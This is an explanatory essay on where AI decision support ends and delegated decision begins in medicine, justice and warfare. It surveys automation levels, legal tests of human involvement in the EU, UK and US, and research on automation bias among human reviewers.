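# Where decision support ends and delegated decision begins in high-stakes AI

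## What it means to support a decision and what it means to make one

Hospitals, courts and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in choices that can lead to a person's death or loss of liberty. Software estimates which patients are about to deteriorate and how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and it lists buildings or people that an army might attack. Many laws, ethical codes and campaigns share the rule that a machine may advise on such choices but a human must make them. The rule permits *decision support*, in which a person weighs a system's output with other information before deciding. It rules out the *delegated decision*, in which the system's output settles the outcome, whether or not a person signs the decision.

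Some advocates want the rule to be a *bright-line ban*, which forbids machines to make a class of decisions whatever the costs and benefits in a particular case. Such a ban is workable only if a hospital manager, a judge or an inspector can tell whether a system supports decisions or makes them, which is harder than the wording suggests. A signature on a form shows that a person was there but not whether they weighed the decision. The same program, showing the same recommendation, may support a decision on a quiet ward but make it on a crowded one where nobody has time to read past the first line. Most high-stakes decisions also involve a series of smaller ones, and software may have made several of those before anyone has anything to sign.

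### Four stages and ten levels

The usual vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines comes from engineering. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do all or part of any stage, and how much it does in one stage does not determine how much it does in the next.

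Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a useful example. A doctor who suspects it must decide quickly whether to start antibiotics and fluids, since delay can kill and unnecessary treatment also does harm. On a ward without automation, nurses take the readings, and the doctor interprets them, picks a treatment and writes the order. Suppose the hospital then installs software that collects temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results on one screen. The software now does much of the gathering, but the doctor still interprets the results and chooses the treatment. Next the hospital adds a model that analyzes the readings and produces a *risk score*, a number or category estimating how likely a person is to suffer harm (or, in criminal justice, to reoffend or miss court). A later version recommends a particular antibiotic at a particular dose, so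 the software now helps choose the treatment. Finally the hospital connects the software to the pharmacy and the infusion pump, and treatment can begin without anyone typing an order.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out ten levels of automation for choosing an action and carrying it out. Applied to the sepsis ward, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the doctor chooses and acts alone |
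| 2 | Shows the full set of treatment options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one treatment |
| 5 | Starts that treatment if the doctor approves |
| 6 | Gives the doctor a limited time to veto, then starts treatment |
| 7 | Starts treatment, then informs the doctor |
| 8 | Starts treatment and informs the doctor only on request |
| 9 | Starts treatment and informs the doctor only if its own program calls for it |
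| 10 | Chooses and acts alone, ignoring the doctor |

The levels on this ladder run in order of increasing machine authority. None is labelled "decision", and the ordering gives no reason to treat one step as more important than any other, so the ladder alone doesn't show where "advise but not decide" would set a limit.

### Approval steps and vetoes

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 does differ in kind. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". This is an *approval step*, and nothing happens unless a human agrees. At level 6 the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". With this *veto*, the system acts by default, but a human can stop or change what it does. Baum and Laux compare the approval step to a gate and the veto to a switch.

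One pair of definitions depends on whether a decision process can produce a decision without the person. A human is "in the loop" if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without that human's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. A human is "on the loop" if every default run produces a decision, but in at least one possible run the human steps in and prevents, modifies or overrides it.

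If an emergency calls the doctor away from the sepsis ward just as the recommendation appears, the patient gets no antibiotics at level 5, but at level 6 the antibiotics start when the time runs out. An absent or distracted doctor will therefore tend to leave sick patients untreated under an approval step and let wrong treatments through under a veto. Neither arrangement is safer in general, which suggests that keeping a human in the loop and keeping patients safe are separate aims.

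The phrase "human in the loop" often blurs these distinctions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that writers use it for almost any human involvement, and that it makes vendors' systems seem safe without saying what the human does. They prefer plain questions about the design, such as whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits to be told to act. The same difference separates levels 5 and 6.

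American medicine has drawn this line in its billing rules. The American Medical Association maintains the codes doctors use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, divides medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software supplies relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and leaves the interpretation to others. Autonomous software interprets the data itself, at one of three levels. At Level I, a doctor must implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts managing the patient and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

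Level I has an approval step and Levels II and III have vetoes, yet all three are labelled "autonomous". This is because the panel classifies software by its output and the role of that output in care. A definite diagnosis counts as autonomous output even where nothing follows until a doctor agrees, so a product with "autonomous" in its billing code may still be decision support. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel revised the scheme because applicants and reviewers wanted clearer borders between the categories, and doctors wanted to know when they had to interpret an output themselves and when it could stand alone. The panel has accepted 43 codes under the scheme, up from one in 2021.

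Vetoes also differ in when the human can act. Baum and Laux distinguish between a person who watches and can intervene before an output takes effect, one who reviews logs every week, and one who sets limits in advance. Only the first can change the current patient's treatment. The weekly reviewer can have the software adjusted for later patients, while the person who sets limits, such as an alarm threshold, influences every case without seeing the individual patients.

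### The approver who always says yes

Suppose the doctor at level 5 approves every recommendation within two seconds, all year. On Baum and Laux's definition, this doctor is still in the loop, because no treatment can start without the click, however routine it has become. Their definition concerns whether an output can occur, not whether anyone's judgment shaped it, and they say explicitly that a person whose approval is required may still provide no oversight. They reserve "human oversight", the phrase in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for people who are prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene. A well-prepared doctor with a veto may therefore protect patients better than a bored doctor who must approve each treatment.

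Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, put the same doctor on the other side. They borrow a device from the theory of computation, the oracle machine: a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the human is the source. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and stopping the machine does not count as an output. From this they derive three arrangements:

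- *trivial monitoring*, in which the program asks no real question and the human can only let it proceed or halt it;
- *endpoint action*, in which it asks one real question at the end and the answer is the output;
- *involved interaction*, in which it asks more than one, with no limit necessarily fixed in advance.

Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. A driver offered only one route is a trivial monitor, which they class as being on the loop. A doctor who can only accept or reject a single proposed sepsis treatment is in the same position.

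So a person who clicks to approve or reject a proposal is in the loop under one scheme and on the loop under the other. Much of the disagreement is about what a refusal is. Rejecting a route planner's suggestion seems to leave no output, but in high-stakes cases a refusal is itself an outcome, such as a patient going without antibiotics, a prisoner staying in prison or a strike not happening. That favours Baum and Laux's view that a yes-or-no approver holds real power over the outcome. But Chiodo and colleagues are right that such an approver has no say in what the machine proposes.

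Neither scheme was designed to detect how people use the power they hold, so three more terms are needed. *De facto delegation* is an arrangement that is formally decision support but in which the human almost never changes the outcome for reasons of their own. *Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs without examining them, for any reason, such as haste, boredom or an employer's targets. *Automation bias* is following automated advice against other available evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The last two can occur separately. A doctor who studies the whole chart and then trusts the score over a laboratory result that contradicts it shows automation bias without rubber-stamping.

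De facto delegation does not imply carelessness. A diligent doctor working with very accurate software may also change almost nothing, so counting rejections cannot distinguish that doctor from one who never checks the recommendations. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a doctor rejects 50, the *override rate* (the share of all recommendations that the human rejects or changes) is 5 per cent. If 40 of the 50 rejected recommendations were wrong, the *error-catch rate* (the share of wrong recommendations that the human rejects) is 40 per cent, and the *false-override rate* (the share of right recommendations that the human rejects) is 10 in 900, or about 1 per cent. A second doctor who rejects 50 at random has the same override rate but catches, on average, only 5 of the 100 errors.

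### Which process is "the decision"

We have assumed so far that the decision is whether to start antibiotics. Suppose the software screens 300 patients overnight and alerts the doctor to the 12 with the highest scores. A doctor must approve any treatment for those 12. For the other 288, the software has in effect decided that nobody will consider sepsis unless a nurse happens to notice something. The doctor is therefore in the loop if "the decision" means whom to treat among the 12, but no one is in the loop if it means whose case a doctor looks at.

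Baum and Laux accept this consequence. They write that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, and they illustrate this with a self-driving car in which the driver's role differs from one function to another. The car waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop for routing. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could react, so the only human influence comes from whoever set the braking thresholds beforehand.

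In public institutions, the early steps in a decision can matter more than the final step. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, as when need becomes a predicted cost or merit becomes a score. The EU's highest court similarly held in its SCHUFA ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The starkest example is *targeting software*, a system that finds, ranks or recommends people or objects for attack, with a human approving the strike. The strike requires an officer's approval, but that approval may have played no part in how a name got on the list.

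The process can also be defined too broadly. In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported on a dispute among AI executives over whether people should ever hand decisions to very capable systems. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to "surrender human free will". He objected that the press had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sound but limited, because completing a whole task still involves decisions. A self-driving car, for example, decides when to brake for a pedestrian. A rule against machines making life-and-death decisions must therefore specify which process it covers, or each side will choose the process that supports its position.

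### Judgment formed beside the system or through it

Two people can have the same control over a decision but differ in where their judgment comes from. Baum and Laux treat the source of the judgment as a second dimension, separate from the causal one. In arrangements they call complementary, the human could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means, and the system only adds information. In hybrid arrangements, the human's judgment could not have had the same content without the system. They stress that the difference is a matter of degree.

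A judge deciding on parole with a risk score is an example of independent judgment in the loop, because the judge considers the score alongside the law, the facts of the case and an impression of the person. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display, which overlays scans and AI-generated tissue labels on the field of view, is equally necessary to the operation but relies on the display to see some tissue boundaries. The same contrast exists among people who can veto an AI system's decisions. The supervisor of a fleet of warehouse robots can look at the camera feeds and form a view without the robots' planning software, whereas a clinician who has worked for years with an intensive-care warning system may have come to recognize danger by the same signs the system uses.

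The parole example describes how a judge is supposed to reason. Only experiments on deference can show whether judges, or anyone else, keep their own view once they have seen a number. The intensive-care example is more troubling for anyone who hopes to use a human as a check because, on Baum and Laux's account, the system's influence persists even when the clinician overrules it. An override shows that the clinician disagreed with one output, but a clinician who learned from the system what a dangerous case looks like may still miss the same dangerous cases it does.

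## Legal tests for whether a human made the decision

A court can't observe a reviewer's reasoning, so a law that reserves decisions for humans needs some outward sign that a human made them, and legislators have chosen different signs. Under European data-protection law, the test is whether a person took part at all, and British law now also requires that the person's part be meaningful. The test in the EU's AI Act is whether the person was equipped to oversee the system. American device law considers whether a doctor could check the software's reasoning, and two recent state laws consider who holds a professional licence. The same hospital ward can pass one of these tests and fail another, and a signature satisfies some of them far more easily than others.

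### "Based solely on automated processing"

The earliest rule against solely automated decisions was a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying only on automated processing in decisions that assessed a person's behaviour (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU extended the idea beyond courts in 1995 and later included it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their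 view and contest the outcome.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities issued in 2017, human involvement takes a decision outside this rule only if it is meaningful, so an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having a reviewer rubber-stamp every score. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

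The largest recent case did not test any of that. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software had suspended drivers whom it linked to fraud or whose ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) traces the investigation to complaints from 171 French drivers about practices between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. Rijo (2026) reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that no human reviewed the deactivations, so system logs would be enough to show the breach.

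If Uber had paid someone to click "confirm", the regulator would have needed to show that the person wasn't really making the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. This difficulty also affects organisations, because the GDPR requires them to be able to demonstrate their own compliance. A company with no record of what its reviewers looked at has little evidence to show a regulator. If a sham review goes unchallenged, the company avoids a fine, and the people affected lose the rights to intervention and contest that come with automated decisions.

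The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22, which regulators and courts read as a prohibition. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions, but adds that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states settled their negotiating position only in October 2026, so the existing article still applies.

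### When a score is already a decision

An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by calculating a score and leaving the decision to another organisation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

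The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) after considering three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the Court held that the word is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which the scoring did. Third, it must significantly affect the person, and the Court held that it did because the German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score that "plays a determining role" in granting credit is therefore itself a decision under Article 22.

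Under this reasoning, the bank's employee matters only for the last condition, as evidence of how much the score counts, so the employee's presence does not make the process human. The Court was worried about circumvention. If the score were mere preparation, the agency would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't have the information.

The Court set no threshold for how heavily others must rely on a score before it becomes a decision. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, the Court took the phrase about a lender drawing "strongly" on the score from the referring court's account of the facts.

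Suppose an outside firm calculates the scores in the earlier sepsis example. For the 12 flagged patients, the score may decide little, since a doctor examines each of them. For the other 288, a low score almost always means that nobody considers treatment. That is much closer to OQ's refused loan, and the effect on a patient whom the software misses is clearly significant. On this reading, the ruling applies most naturally to the unflagged patients, for whom there is no form to sign.

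The hospital would then face a stricter rule, because the scores use health data. Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may rest on such data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. The provision of care, the usual legal ground for handling medical records, is not one of these exceptions. An unconscious patient can't consent, so the hospital would need a statute. If the hospital ran the software itself, however, it would hold both the score and the patient's file, which would mostly close the gap in protection that troubled the Court. The dispute would probably depend on what the doctors did, on which the ruling offers less guidance.

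Criminal risk scores fall under a 2016 directive, which applies instead of the GDPR when police, prosecutors or prisons process data for criminal-law purposes. Article 11 of the directive contains a similar prohibition, which national law can lift if it provides at least a right to human intervention. The Court has not extended its SCHUFA reasoning to parole. But if a parole board releases only 3 of the 200 prisoners whom a program rates as high risk, a lawyer could argue that the score plays a determining role, however long the board deliberated.

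The lawyer could be wrong, because the board and the program may both have relied on the same record of violent offences, and the board might have refused the same 197 prisoners without a score. Cases where the file and the score supported different decisions would be better evidence. A sham approver who always follows the score would fail the SCHUFA test, and an honest approver might also fail it. American courts have faced the same problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score but not treat it as determinative.

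### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and has now replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and the more the decision depends on a score, the harder it is to call the human involvement meaningful. The Act puts into statute what the European authorities had put only into guidelines.

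Parliament tightened the legal test but relaxed the rules for organisations that fail it. Rijo explains that since 5 February 2026 organisations may make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive categories of data are involved. A lender that fails the test can therefore keep using its software, but it must tell applicants about the decision and let them contest it before a human. A hospital still faces the stricter rules because it uses health data, so it has a stronger reason to insist that its doctors' involvement is meaningful.

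The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, had already described such involvement in its guidance on AI, written under the old Article 22. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it with other factors instead of applying it routinely. If they routinely agree with the system and the organisation cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance sets no minimum time per case, but review time still matters as evidence, since a reviewer who approved a forty-page file after twenty seconds can't have considered it.

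An investigator would therefore look for training records, caseloads, logs of which documents the reviewer opened, and past disagreements, including what happened to the staff who disagreed. A sham approver should fail this test if somebody investigates. Ministers can also move the boundary, because the Act lets them specify by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons rely on the same adjective when they call for "meaningful human control".

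### Equipped to oversee: the EU's AI Act

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires someone who can correct the system. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, criminal justice and border control. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

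Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act defines as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU rule that names a cognitive bias. Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority" and to support them.

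One paragraph of Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a more concrete test for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. An inspector could check compliance by looking for two names and two times in a log, but the log would not show whether those people compared the faces or just clicked to confirm. Even careful checkers may make the same mistake if both start from the match the software proposed.

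None of these oversight duties applies yet in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's amended *Article 113* moves the start date for the listed high-risk uses, including criminal justice and biometric identification, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028. Certain transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before the Omnibus they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

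One of the EU AI Act's original bans, which have applied since February 2025, distinguishes advice from decision. It forbids systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A breach would show in the case file as the absence of such facts. An officer who merely signs the prediction adds no facts, so the signature should not exempt the system from the ban.

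Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty on automation bias will be easy to enforce once it begins. Awareness is a state of mind, and a provider may be tempted to treat an on-screen warning as enough. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a warning that changes nothing should not count. But it is rarely possible to tell from a single bad decision whether bias caused it, and rerunning a workplace's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. There is no standard test for automation bias. The nearest model is the Implicit Association Test for unconscious prejudice, and psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. That leaves expert testimony about working conditions. An expert could examine what staff had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

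Proving bias also requires some idea of the unbiased answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which a provider promises that its software will select every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A reviewer who accepts the list may have trusted the software too much, or may have judged that a difference of one person was fair. Bias is even harder to prove in court decisions, because no standard outside the legal procedure can establish that a judicial decision was correct. It is often easier to prove in medicine, where later tests may show whether a patient had sepsis.

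The duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. It can change the interface and the instructions, but the hospital or court sets the workload. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26 as requiring deployers to raise awareness too, to the extent that they control the causes. This reading is plausible, but the requirement is not in the text. The two also warn that providers may push reviewers towards rejecting too much, since the Act names only the error of accepting too much. The people affected by the decisions would suffer some of the resulting harm.

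Some systems on the high-risk list may avoid Article 14 altogether, because a provider can judge for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a system meant only to support them. The Omnibus simplified the registration of exempted systems, though providers must still document their reasoning and authorities can ask for it. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a reoffending score could not be exempted this way.

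A sham approver has a fair chance of satisfying Article 14. The hospital could train its doctors, warn them about automation bias and give them a working override button, and they could still approve everything. A regulator might argue that such oversight was not effective, but would face all the problems of proof just described. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a system can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still produce an automated decision under Article 22, because the test in the SCHUFA ruling is what determined the outcome.

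### A basis the doctor can check

In the United States the line between advice and decision helps to determine whether software is a medical device. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, takes some decision-support software out of the device rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment;
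- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on them.

The fourth criterion is the closest that American device law comes to defining decision support. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that the software's maker explain in plain language what the program is for, which inputs it uses, how its logic works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. A doctor can read all of that without being able to redo the calculation, so for a complex statistical model "review" may mean little more than judging whether the method sounds reasonable. The agency also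 excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything, so a sepsis alarm would normally count as a device.

The January revision relaxed one point. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a specific directive instead of a set of options did not qualify. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The doctor then has one proposal to accept or refuse.

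Software can pass this test and avoid being classed as a device even if a doctor approves its output without ever opening the explanation, because the test concerns what the software is designed and intended to allow. A missing explanation, or marketing that invites doctors to act on the output without checking it, would be evidence of a breach by the manufacturer. Software that fails the test becomes subject to the FDA's ordinary device controls, which for many products include a review before sale, but it is not banned.

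### Decisions reserved for licensed professionals

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs how health insurers decide whether care is medically necessary. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that determination. The law deliberately leaves software free to approve claims by itself, so it requires a human only where a mistake would withhold care.

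A denial that no qualified professional has signed is a plain breach. A signed denial is harder to judge, but the statute also requires the professional to, among other things, review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Records showing that the reviewer never opened the chart, or signed hundreds of denials within an hour, would therefore be evidence of a breach. Insurers have already been accused of signing denials at that rate. Sham approval breaches the law but could continue for a long time in practice, because a patient who receives a signed denial letter can't see the access logs. Regulators can see them, and the law also lets them inspect the software.

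Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on AI in psychotherapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for tasks such as keeping notes. They may not let it "make independent therapeutic decisions", detect clients' emotions or mental states, or communicate with clients therapeutically. They also may not let it produce treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

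These prohibitions differ in how much they depend on the therapist's attention. The clause on treatment plans has the familiar weakness that a therapist can approve a plan after reading only its title, and the state would have to prove that no real review took place. The ban on therapeutic conversation has no approval step, so if a chatbot counsels a client on a therapist's behalf, the transcript proves the breach even if the therapist read and approved every message before it went out.

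## Why people follow machine advice, and what weakens the habit

Careful people follow wrong advice from machines too, not only careless ones like a therapist who approves a treatment plan after reading only its title. Psychologists distinguish two forms of this tendency, which is called automation bias. A doctor on the sepsis ward makes an *error of commission* by ordering antibiotics for a wrongly flagged patient despite normal laboratory results, and an *error of omission* by walking past a deteriorating patient because the software raised no alarm.

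### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

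Each student dealt with 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 per cent, even though an instrument on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

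The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 against 84 for the others, because the aid's benefit on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused on the other twelve. Anyone choosing by average results would therefore keep the aid and accept a kind of error that hardly occurred without it.

Professional pilots behaved similarly. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested trained crews in airline-type cockpits with similar traps, and described the bias as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking". Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that, in simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of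 fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another team's study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper checklists.

Later researchers have found the effect in many other kinds of work. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from the previous ten years, with 19,774participants. Most found that wrong advice pulled people, including experienced radiologists, towards wrong answers, but a few did not. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed low algorithmic scores more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Two other teams also found that people favoured advice that fitted their existing beliefs,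 and saw no general deference to machines. Errors of commission are well replicated, but their frequency depends on the task and on whether the advice is welcome.

### How the habit forms

Raja Parasuraman, who helped devise the ten levels of automation, later reviewed this research with Dietrich Manzey. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains the habit mainly through attention. People with several tasks spend less time looking at whatever the machine appears to be covering. That is sensible up to a point, since freeing attention is one reason to install the machine. In Skitka's experiment, however, the students with the aid checked less but followed the target no better than the others and found the work just as hard. Romeo and Conti also cite an earlier review which found that the bias occurs even when people have only one task, and grows as the machine's output becomes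 harder to verify.

People who see a run of correct outputs learn that checking is a waste of effort. If a system is right 98 per cent of the time, a new reviewer has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors in the first fifty cases. Early impressions last. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first. In another, people carried trust from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues.

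People can follow a machine without believing it is infallible. Skitka's students thought the aid gave correct directives about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. The more strongly students agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility, the more wrong directives they tended to follow (a correlation of 0.66). Students who gave lower estimates of the aid's accuracy tended to follow fewer. These are correlations, and the students answered the questions after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than why they did it.

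In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants and flight decks, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a machine's rare errors are so hard for people to catch. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, she argued, and leave the operators to watch for failures and take over when one happens. But even a motivated person cannot keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator now uses them only in the most difficult situations. If the computer also weighs more information than a person can handle in the time, the operator can check only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that fail least may need the most spending on training.

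A doctor who has always had a risk score gets little practice at recognising sepsis without one, so the doctor may become less useful as a check on the software as it improves. Laboratory experiments are too short to show this. They also use machines that fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate, because researchers need enough errors to count. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, which regularly reminded the students to be careful. People could well defer more to a system that fails once in a thousand cases.

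### When yielding is the right choice

Following a machine is not always a bias. Suppose that a doctor and a program each judge whether patients have sepsis, and that half of the patients do. The program is right in 98 per cent of cases and the doctor in 90 per cent, whichever answer is true. Their errors are independent, meaning that the program is no more likely to be wrong about the patients whom the doctor gets wrong. Out of 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

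| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 882 | 98 |
| Program wrong | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the program disagree about 116 of 1,000 patients, and the program is right about 98 of them. When they disagree, the probability that the program is right is therefore 98/116, or about 84 per cent. A rational doctor with no further evidence defers to it every time. The final answer is then wrong for 20 patients, the same number as without the doctor. Because the doctor's approval never changes the answer, the decision has in effect been delegated to the program.

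A doctor who always insisted on their own answer would catch 18 of the program's 20 errors, or 90 per cent. But they would also reject 98 correct answers. With the two errors they missed, 100 patients would end up with the wrong answer, compared with 20 if the doctor had always accepted the program's. Telling reviewers to be more independent can therefore lead to five times as many wrong answers.

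The calculation changes if the doctor knows which of their own judgments to trust. Suppose the doctor is 99 per cent accurate on the half of patients who seem clear-cut and 81 per cent accurate on the rest, which still averages 90. If the program is equally accurate on both groups, the doctor should overrule it on the clear-cut patients and defer to it on the rest. That reduces the expected number of wrong answers from 20 to 15. The harm from each error also matters. If failing to treat sepsis is more than about five and a half times as harmful as treating it needlessly, the doctor should start treatment whenever either of them suspects it, even though the program is usually right.

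The assumption of independent errors is generous, since the doctor and the program often read the same chart. In the extreme case, the doctor is wrong about every patient whom the program gets wrong, plus 80 more. The program is then right in every disagreement, but agreement is much less reassuring, because 20 of the 920 shared answers are wrong, compared with 2 of 884 when errors are independent. MIT researchers found that even a very capable assistant can make a person less accurate if the person does not realise that it is repeating what they already know, according to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026). Nour ITS (2026), in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, describes the mistake as treating repeated evidence as an independent second opinion.

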